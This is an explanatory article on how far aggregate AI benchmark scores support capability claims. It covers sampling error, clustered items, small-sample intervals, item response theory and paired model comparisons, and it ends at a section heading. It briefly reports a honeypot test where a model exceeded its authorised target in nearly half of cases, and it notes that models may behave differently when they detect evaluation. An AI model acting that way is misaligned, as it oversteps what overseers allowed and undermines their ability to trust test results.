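# Aggregate benchmark scores as evidence of AI capability: statistical validity and its limits

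## What is an aggregate benchmark score, and what is it used to claim?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each separately scored question or task is an item. An aggregate score is one number that summarises results over many items or benchmarks, such as a percentage correct, a leaderboard rank or an index. Developers publish these scores in evaluation reports, which may be a launch page or the longer "system card" that accompanies a new model.

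Benchmark scores have influenced funding and research effort for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a long decline in AI interest and funding partly to a 1987 speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on which the AI of the day could not beat simpler statistical methods. The revival began in 2012, when a neural network clearly beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark.

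Developers now use scores to check models during training and to advertise them afterwards. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on a single benchmark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports, which help them decide what to buy and how to use it. There is less evidence about investors, though Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, built a benchmark around the industries where they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue. Under the EU AI Act, according to Eriksson and colleagues,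 benchmarks help to show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and help to decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

### How a run becomes a number

GPQA Diamond is a 198-item multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, according to the leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for its September flagship, reports that the model scored 96.0% on the test.

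Software called a harness runs such a test. It provides any tools, sends the model each question with instructions, extracts the chosen option from the reply and compares it with the answer key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The score is the average over all items, so 190 right answers out of 198 give 95.96%, or 96.0% after rounding.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For this reason, evaluators often run each item several times and average the results. OpenAI's table lists the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6% on GPQA Diamond. A single pass over 198 items can't produce that score, because 187 right answers make 94.4% and 188 make 94.9%. The figure is presumably an average of several attempts, unless it is based on a slightly different set of items.

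When a model attempts each item several times, the evaluator has to decide how to combine the attempts, and that decision can change the same model's score. Suppose a model always gets 180 of the 198 items right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 18 right. Its average over many attempts is 95.5%. If an item counts as solved when any one of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 99.7%. If all five must succeed, it is 91.2%.

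Published results use all three rules. On SRE-Bench, a benchmark for software reverse engineering, OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 88.0% when the model has one try at each task, and 99.2% when a success on any of four tries counts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the successor model was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions on a data-analysis benchmark.

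An index adds another layer of averaging. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Some of the evaluations produce pass rates. Another produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons of the models' work, and the company rescales that rating before including it in the average. A score on the index is therefore not the percentage of questions a model answered correctly, although it looks like one.

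### The system behind the score

A benchmark tests a system, though the column heading in a results table is usually the name of a model. The system includes the model, a prompt, tools, a setting for reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), and the computers and software that served it. OpenAI notes under its tables that the scores are the maximum at any effort, and that its research environment may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that customers use. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

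Sometimes the system includes a second model. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model (one that takes over in cases such as when the first refuses a request). Excluding those tasks gives a cleaner measure of Fable alone, but a customer whose product includes the fallback might prefer a score that counts them.

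### Capability and propensity

GPQA Diamond measures capability, or what a system can do, while other tests measure propensity, or what a system tends to do when it has several options. OpenAI's tables report both kinds of result as percentages. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. A variant with a "honeypot" tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0.0%. The newer model was therefore better at attacking software but, in that test, less inclined to go beyond its authorised target, and neither result could have been inferred from the other.

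The two kinds of test also call for different conditions. An evaluator who wants to know the limit of a capability tries to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only show that the elicitation was poor. A propensity test measures how often a behavior occurs under the test's conditions, and that frequency may be different when people use the system under other conditions.

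### From 96% to claims about the world

A reader who sees the 96.0% on GPQA Diamond might take any of these claims from it:

1. Observed score: in OpenAI's testing, the harness marked 96.0% of GPT-6 Astra's answers correct.
2. Benchmark accuracy: over many runs on these 198 questions, the system would average about 96%.
3. Generalized accuracy: it would also get about 96% of new questions of the same kind right.
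4. The named capability: it has an expert's command of graduate-level science.
5. Performance in use: a laboratory that puts scientific questions to it will get correct and useful answers.
6. Assurance about behaviour: people who rely on it can be justifiably confident that it will behave acceptably, including in situations that nobody tested.

The leaderboard page's figure of 69.7% for PhD-level experts makes the fourth claim tempting. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than any of these claims. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he closed a press briefing with those words. OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman was not basing his statement on one science test, but high scores across several benchmarks help make such a statement sound plausible.

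Only the observed score is a record of something that happened. Inferring benchmark accuracy from it requires assuming that the run was typical, meaning that the harness worked, the attempts were a fair sample of how the system answers, and nobody picked an unusually lucky run.

Inferring generalized accuracy from a GPQA Diamond score assumes that the 198 items are a representative sample of some wider population, and that neither the items nor their answers were in the model's training data. That population is narrower than science questions in general, because the test keeps only questions that expert annotators answered correctly and non-experts mostly got wrong. The score therefore generalizes, at best, to other questions that would pass the same filter.

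How well a benchmark score supports a claim about a broader capability depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the concept it is said to measure. It is fairly safe to say that GPQA Diamond measures how well a model answers hard multiple-choice science questions. Understanding science involves much more, such as designing an experiment or noticing that a question makes no sense, and the test has no items for those abilities.

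Claims about performance in use depend on external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. The users' tasks, prompts and tools have to resemble the tested ones closely enough, and the product they buy has to resemble the system that the evaluator ran. A system with high scores can still leave users dissatisfied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says feedback was mostly negative as a result. This is one commentator's reading of user reactions, so it is only an example and doesn't show how large the gap is.

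The claim that a system will behave well requires the strongest assumptions. Good performance on ordinary tasks has to carry over to rare and untested ones, and the system has to behave the same way when nobody is testing it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. The claim is also about propensity (what the system tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do). A system could score perfectly on GPQA Diamond and have almost any disposition toward its users, so confidence in its behaviour has to come from other evidence.

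When one of these assumptions fails, the score no longer supports the claims beyond it, though they may still be true. Other evidence can support later claims directly. For example, a trial in a working laboratory is direct evidence of performance in use, whatever the model scored on GPQA Diamond. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant needs the later claims, but many readers don't. A developer checking whether last night's training run damaged the model can often rely on benchmark accuracy alone.

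### Random and systematic error

Even the early steps involve two kinds of error. The first, random error, comes partly from which items happened to end up in the benchmark and partly from which answer the model happened to give on a particular attempt. The balance between these two sources varies from test to test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarizes *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on word problems about simple tables than on problems about the validity of logical statements, but their success varied more from question to question on the word problems.

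The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. If evaluators gave GPT-6 Astra many versions of GPQA Diamond, each with 198 new questions of the same kind, the scores would scatter around the system's true accuracy, and the standard error describes how widely. Evaluators can estimate it from a single run. For a score of 96% on 198 independent questions, it is about 1.4 percentage points.

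A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, usually the score plus or minus about two standard errors, which here is roughly 93% to 99%. The customary 95% level means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise 100 times with fresh questions, about 95 of the 100 intervals would contain the true value. The interval does not describe how much the model's accuracy varies from day to day.

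The interval's width also depends on whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the items in the benchmark, so its interval excludes the uncertainty from how those items were selected and is narrower. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% reported uncertainty or statistical tests.

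Systematic error pushes scores in one direction. If a model's training data contained the answers to ten GPQA Diamond questions it would otherwise have missed, its score would be about five points too high every time the test was run. Choosing among results can have a similar effect. When several effort settings are about equally good, one will score highest by luck, and reporting that score overstates what the system would score next time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tune settings on different items from those used for the final score, and calls not doing so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The inflation in OpenAI's 96.0% is probably small, since more effort generally improves performance and the best-scoring setting may well be the best one.

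An ordinary confidence interval covers only random error. Four times as many items would halve the standard error and narrow the interval, but if the same share of answers had leaked, the score would still be five points too high.

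## How uncertain is a single score?

Until recently, developers usually printed the highest score in a table in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed treating a benchmark run as an experiment, and later researchers have mostly built on its framework or disputed it. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, assumes that the items in a benchmark are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the score over that whole population.

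When each item earns 0 or 1, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of items. For 96% on 198 items answered once, that is √(0.96 × 0.04/198) = 0.0139, the 1.4 percentage points given earlier. With the exact multiplier of 1.96 standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 93.3% to 98.7%.

Scores near the middle of the scale are less certain. A model that scored 50% on the same 198 items would have a standard error of 3.6 points. Reducing the standard error at 96% to half a point would take more than 1,500 items.

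The formula applies only to items scored 0 or 1. If items can earn partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. Miller found that Meta's Llama 3 technical report used the 0-or-1 formula for partial-credit scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

### What repeated attempts gain

Miller splits the score on an item into the model's average over endless attempts at that item and a random departure from this average on any one attempt. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits in the same way. One part, B, comes from differences between items, since the model finds some easier than others. The other part, W, comes from inconsistency within an item. With K attempts at each item,

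SE² = (B + W/K)/n

so more attempts reduce only the second part.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so the variance of the score with K attempts per item is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one. Two attempts cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error falls less, by 29% with four attempts and by at most 42% with any number.

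Real models often gain less than this, because they are more consistent. If ρ is the share of the single-attempt variance that comes from differences between items, making K attempts per item multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. In Miller's example, ρ = 1/3. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ρ for 14 systems on coding problems and found a median of 0.744. At that value, four attempts lower the standard error by about 10%, and unlimited attempts would lower it by only 14%. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute saw a similar pattern in *HiBayES* (2025) on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. They ran each task about ten times per model, and on most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. When models are this consistent, an evaluator who wants a more precise estimate for new items should spend the money on more items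 rather than more attempts.

On some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can remove the within-item part of the uncertainty. If the model answers straight away, the evaluator can score the item by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This has the same effect as averaging over endless attempts, but it doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer.

Miller advises against another shortcut, lowering the temperature just to shrink the error. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the model picks the likeliest word every time. In the first of Miller's two examples with true/false questions, the model's chance of a right answer again varies evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above 50% and always wrongly if it was below. W disappears, but B triples from 1/12 to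 1/4. The total for a single attempt was already 1/4 before the change, so the error is no smaller, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it with repeats.

In the second example, the chances of a correct answer range from 1/3 to 1, and setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score itself from 67% to 75%. The evaluator would then report a score that users wouldn't get at the normal temperature. Results may not be repeatable even at temperature zero, since *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware as a separate source of randomness.

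### Items that share a source

These formulas all assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks have groups of related items. The reading tests DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM gives each of its 250 grade-school math problems in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it, so another question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new one.

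Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single item.

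Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on the three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how many independent items would give the same precision, calculated as the number of items divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Simple SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
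| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

For this purpose, DROP is only about a third as informative as RACE-H, even though it looks like the largest of the three tests. The size of the correction depends on how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, which an evaluator can't know without item-level results.

The correction also needs a reasonable number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a mathematics problem from one template. It drew 100 items at a time from fewer and fewer templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread of the scores tripled. Its coverage, the share of intervals containing the true value, fell from 99% to 54%.

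Resampling whole templates instead of single items improved coverage, to 97% with 50 templates and 85% with 10. But for coding tasks taken from software repositories, the same method had zero coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because there was no other repository to compare it with. The paper's remedy is to use earlier results from a wider range of sources to estimate how strongly items from one source agree, and widen the interval accordingly.

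### Small benchmarks

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, argue that many newer benchmarks are too small to rely on this theorem. One year's set of AIME mathematics competition problems has 15 items, and MLE-Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. FrontierMath has around 300 problems split into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Expert-made items are also expensive, with CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, costing an estimated $2 million.

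Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data, where the true accuracy was known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then built intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true value. At small sizes, the normal intervals contained it much less often than their stated confidence level, and so did intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to the stated level at all four sizes.

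The normal interval fails near 0% or 100% because it estimates the standard error from the observed score, and that estimate can be far too small. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the benchmark has 20 items. The model gets all 20 right 36% of the time, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 100%. Overall, the supposed 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 64% of the time, compared with about 92% for the Wilson interval.

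On a 43-item benchmark, a model that gets 42 items right scores 97.7%, with an estimated standard error of 2.3 points. The normal interval runs from 93.2% to 102.2%, which includes impossible accuracies and excludes some plausible lower ones.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by going through the possible true accuracies one at a time. For each, it uses the standard error that a model with that accuracy would have, and it keeps the accuracy if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would have a standard error of 5.0 points on 43 items. The observed 97.7% is 1.95 standard errors above 88%, so 88% just stays in. The general solution, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, is

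[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 42 out of 43, or 97.7%, it gives an interval of about 88% to 99.6%. The interval extends much further below the score than above it, because the score can't go above 100%.

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after 42 successes and one failure the plausibilities follow the Beta(43, 2) distribution. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 88.0% to 99.4%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies in the Bayesian interval, whereas the 95% in a confidence interval refers to how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy if the test were repeated many times.

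The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution it used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated them with other distributions. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide with very few items, but the problem shrank quickly as items were added. They also accept that normal intervals are usually good enough with many independent items. For 190 correct answers out of 198, the Wilson interval is 92.2% to 97.9%, about a point lower than the normal interval at both ends. A better interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason not to use one.

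Clustering makes it harder still to estimate uncertainty from a small sample. In simulations with items in clusters of five, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few items. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters kept the right coverage from 10 items up to 300.

### One score, two intervals

Miller's standard error is for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so B drops out of the formula, and what remains is

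SE² = W/(nK)

The hypothetical model from earlier always gets 180 of the 198 items right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 18 right.

| Attempts per item | SE for benchmark accuracy (points) | SE for generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.02 |

With enough repeated attempts at the same questions, an evaluator can estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark as precisely as needed, but attempts beyond the first few do little to reduce uncertainty about its accuracy on new questions.

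The ordinary formula for a single pass gives 1.48 points here, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues found the same on GPQA Diamond in NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026). NIST describes the simple average's intervals as valid for generalized accuracy but "under-confident" for benchmark accuracy.

Treating repeated runs on the same problems as independent results is a common mistake, and it gives an interval that is wrong both for those problems and for new ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used data from five runs on each of 99 coding problems. For the typical system, pooling these as 495 independent results gave an interval 1.96 times as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems themselves and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

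Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores exactly 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is certain, but a formula designed for randomly sampled items would still put a wide interval around it.

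Even for a fixed benchmark, it is hard to estimate what share of the items a model could ever solve, given enough attempts. Ye shows that the data can support only a lower bound on that share, because a model may still have a small chance of solving an item it has failed on every attempt so far. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%.

### Estimating ability and difficulty

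An average gives the same weight to a miss on an easy item and a miss on a hard one. Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, uses that difference. In its simplest form, if P is the chance that a given model succeeds on a given item,

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item

A model with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 3 and a 12% chance at difficulty 5. Software estimates these abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers, with one row for each model and one column for each item. An item that even strong models miss gets a high difficulty, and a model that succeeds on such items gets a high ability.

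A generalized linear mixed model uses an equation of this kind and treats the item difficulties as draws from a distribution, often a bell curve, whose spread it estimates from the data. This distribution represents the wider population of items, and generalized accuracy is the AI model's chance of success averaged over it.

Keller and colleagues compared the mixed model with the simple average and with an average over several attempts per item. They used 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, a set of knowledge questions in several languages. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower for the average over several attempts, and narrowest for the mixed model.

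The mixed model also estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels, such as "hard undergraduate" or "hard graduate", correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, such labels are not a reliable basis for choosing a representative set of questions for a model.

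The narrower intervals depend on assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only for statistical models that are "well specified". Luettgau and colleagues found that a model allowing success rates to cluster near 0 and 1 described the GAIA results better than a more standard one. An analyst who assumed the wrong distribution for success rates could get an interval that looked precise but was in the wrong place. The analyst can partly check a mixed model by comparing its predictions with the data.

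Other versions of item response theory estimate more than two quantities. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, built BenchMIRT from the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions. It estimates several abilities for each model, as well as each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that strong and weak models get right equally often therefore counts for little. Most of the statistics here is old. The talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* calls Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and points out that generalized linear models have been around for half a century.

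### Fewer than twenty results

Testing AI agents on long tasks that involve tools can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so an evaluator may end up with only a dozen results. Luettgau and colleagues criticise Miller's approach for needing roughly 20 to 30 results per group. They propose HiBayES, a framework of Bayesian models with several levels, in which attempts are grouped by task, tasks by domain, and so on up to the AI model being tested.

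The main mechanism is partial pooling, in which results on related tasks influence the estimate for each one. Suppose an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at one hacking task, which on its own suggests a success rate of 100%. Suppose also that success rates on related tasks are scattered loosely around 50%, and that together they count as two extra successes and two extra failures. The estimate becomes 10 out of 12, or 83%. With 80 successes in 80 attempts, the same adjustment would lower the estimate only to 98%.

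Partial pooling works well if the tasks are related. If one task is unlike the others, for example because its solution is on the internet, pooling will pull its estimate in the wrong direction.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that this kind of analysis matters most near a safety threshold. A developer might, for example, treat a success rate above 25% on some dangerous task as cause for concern. Few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, and small samples make the line even less clear. If an agent succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts, exactly 25%, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 57%. To be at least 95% sure that the rate was below the threshold, the developer could accept at most one success in 20, whereas a rule based on the raw score would accept up to four.

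Critics of Bayesian methods usually object that the analyst chooses the prior, and that the prior can decide the answer when there is little data. Luettgau and colleagues reply that others can at least criticize the choice, and that an even prior isn't neutral when earlier models have already shown roughly what to expect. That's a fair reply for research, but it is less reassuring when a developer picks the prior for a test of its own product. In that case, I would want to see whether the conclusion holds under a more pessimistic prior.

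The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim that HiBayES works with very small samples. Its worked examples use thousands of real answers (11,650 for GAIA), and the true values behind real data are unknown, so the intervals can't be checked against them. Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are better evidence that Bayesian intervals work with a handful of items, although they used simpler models.

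### What are the items a sample of?

Every interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the items are roughly a random sample, but benchmark builders rarely sample at random. They write questions or collect them from exams and websites, and discard the ones that are too easy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that 27% of the 445 benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond weren't drawn from a list of all graduate-level science questions, because no such list exists. It's therefore unclear what larger set of questions the range "93% to 99%" applies to.

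I think this objection is correct but less serious than it first appears. It doesn't apply to benchmark accuracy, which describes performance only on the benchmark's own items. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives intervals for the score on a fixed benchmark that keep their stated coverage whatever the outcomes on its tasks. Ye lists situations where the fixed set is the right target, such as reporting a result on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed bank of items, or comparing two models on the same problems (the subject of the next section).

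A narrower claim about new questions is also defensible. If the same writers produced another 198 questions under the same rules and filters, the score on them would probably fall in a range like Miller's. This holds only to the extent that the process is repeatable, and the range must again account for clustering, since a few writers may have supplied many of the questions. Somebody could test the claim by commissioning the second set.

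The interval is also useful as a rough minimum for the uncertainty in a score. If ideal random sampling would leave an uncertainty of nearly three points either way, a claim that needs accuracy to within one point requires further argument. The minimum is rough because a benchmark builder who deliberately balances topics and difficulty can do somewhat better than random sampling.

The objection does rule out 95% confidence about a broad field such as graduate-level science. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a benchmark as a particular mixture of difficulties, which may not match the mixture that matters to the user. The model with an ability of 3, for example, again scores 73% if half the items have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 3, but 91% if nine tenths have difficulty 0 and the rest have difficulty 3. With 10,000 items in each benchmark, both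 intervals would be less than two points wide and far apart, although the model is the same.

Difficulty estimates can partly adjust a benchmark score to an intended use. An evaluator who knows the mix of difficulties in that use can average the model's chances of success over that mix instead of the benchmark's. However, someone must first measure the difficulty of the real tasks on the same scale, and real tasks differ from benchmark items in more than difficulty.

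## When does a higher score show that one model is better?

Suppose model A answers 400 of a benchmark's 500 items correctly and model B answers 415. B leads 83% to 80%. Would it also lead on 500 new items of the same kind?

The simplest test treats the two scores as separate measurements. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

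The two scores have standard errors of 1.79 and 1.68 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of 2.45 points. B's lead is therefore 1.2 standard errors, a ratio called z. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when that chance is below 5%, which requires a z of at least about 1.96.

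### Comparing the models item by item

This calculation does not account for both models answering the same items. If the 500 items happened to be easy, both scores rose, and that increase cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which starts from the difference between the models' scores on each item.

Suppose B alone solves 35 of the items and A alone solves 20. B's score minus A's is +1 on the first group, −1 on the second and 0 on the remaining 445, where both models succeed or both fail. The average difference is (35 − 20)/500, or three points as before. The average squared difference is 55/500 = 0.11, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.1091. The paired standard error is √(0.1091/500), or 1.48 points, so z is now 2.0 and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points.

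The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' item scores, which is 0.64 here:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

B's lead is barely significant at the 5% level, and it isn't significant under a stricter test, the exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only the 55 items on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would occur about 6% of the time. Both results favour B, but not strongly, and the difference between them is too small to justify declaring a winner at 4% and a tie at 6%.

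The same two scores can come with much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on where the models disagree:

| Items only B solves | Items only A solves | SE of the difference (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.76 | 3.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 1.48 | 2.0 |
| 83 | 68 | 2.45 | 1.2 |

A reader who sees only 80% and 83% can't tell which row applies. Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Without those figures, the unpaired formula is a reasonable cautious test. Models tend to get the same items wrong, so a gap that is significant under the unpaired test will normally be significant under the paired one too.

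Some gaps are too small to pass the exact test, whichever questions each model got right. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 1.4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond, which is about three questions in a single pass. Even if Astra had solved those three and missed nothing that Sol got right, two equally good models that disagreed on three questions would split them three to none, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. On a 198-item test, a single-pass lead must be at least six questions, or three points, for the exact test to be able to give a p-value below 5%.

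All of this concerns generalized accuracy. If A and B always gave the same answers, B's lead in benchmark accuracy would be certain.

### How many items does a comparison need?

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For a paired comparison with one attempt per item, the number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item differences / gap²

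The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With the variance from the example, detecting a three-point gap requires 7.85 × 0.1091/0.03², or about 950 items. Without pairing, it would require about 2,600 items.

With only 500 items, the power is 53%, so a developer whose new model really was three points better would fail to find a significant difference almost half the time. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. Miller reaches a similar figure, 969 items, from different assumptions and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

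When the models' answers to the same item vary between attempts, more attempts per item let the test detect smaller gaps. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest gap that the test can detect with 80% power from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6.

Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach statistical significance. Suppose B's true lead were one point and the models disagreed about as often as before. A 500-item test would find a significant lead for B about 10% of the time, and in those cases the measured lead would average 3.6 points, because only leads of at least 2.9 points would be significant. If developers publicise only their significant wins on small benchmarks, many of those wins will overstate the true lead.

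### Reading error bars

Readers often compare scores on a chart by checking whether their error bars overlap. Arawjo reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI labs draw error bars at all, they almost always extend them one standard error each way. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but people treat it as nearly certain to do so. If the bars of two equally precise scores just touch, the scores differ by 1.4 times the standard error of their difference. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

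Bars that show 95% intervals cause the opposite mistake, in which readers see an overlap and dismiss a significant difference. When two of these bars just touch, z is about 2.8 and the chance of a gap that large between equally good models is about 0.6%, so the bars can overlap noticeably and the difference can still be significant. In the running example, A's interval is 76.5% to 83.5% and B's is 79.7% to 86.3%. Each interval contains the other model's score, but the paired comparison gives a z of 2.0. Separate bars can't show how much of the error the two models share. An interval for the difference itself would show directly whether the difference is significant.

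Some error bars are also poorly labelled. Arawjo found that Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, printed its averages with an unexplained "±", and that Anthropic described some bars only as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". If that phrase means resampling the attempts at each problem, the bars cover uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark's own problems but not on new ones. The only report he found with clearly labelled 95% intervals was from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

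### Ranking models with ten questions

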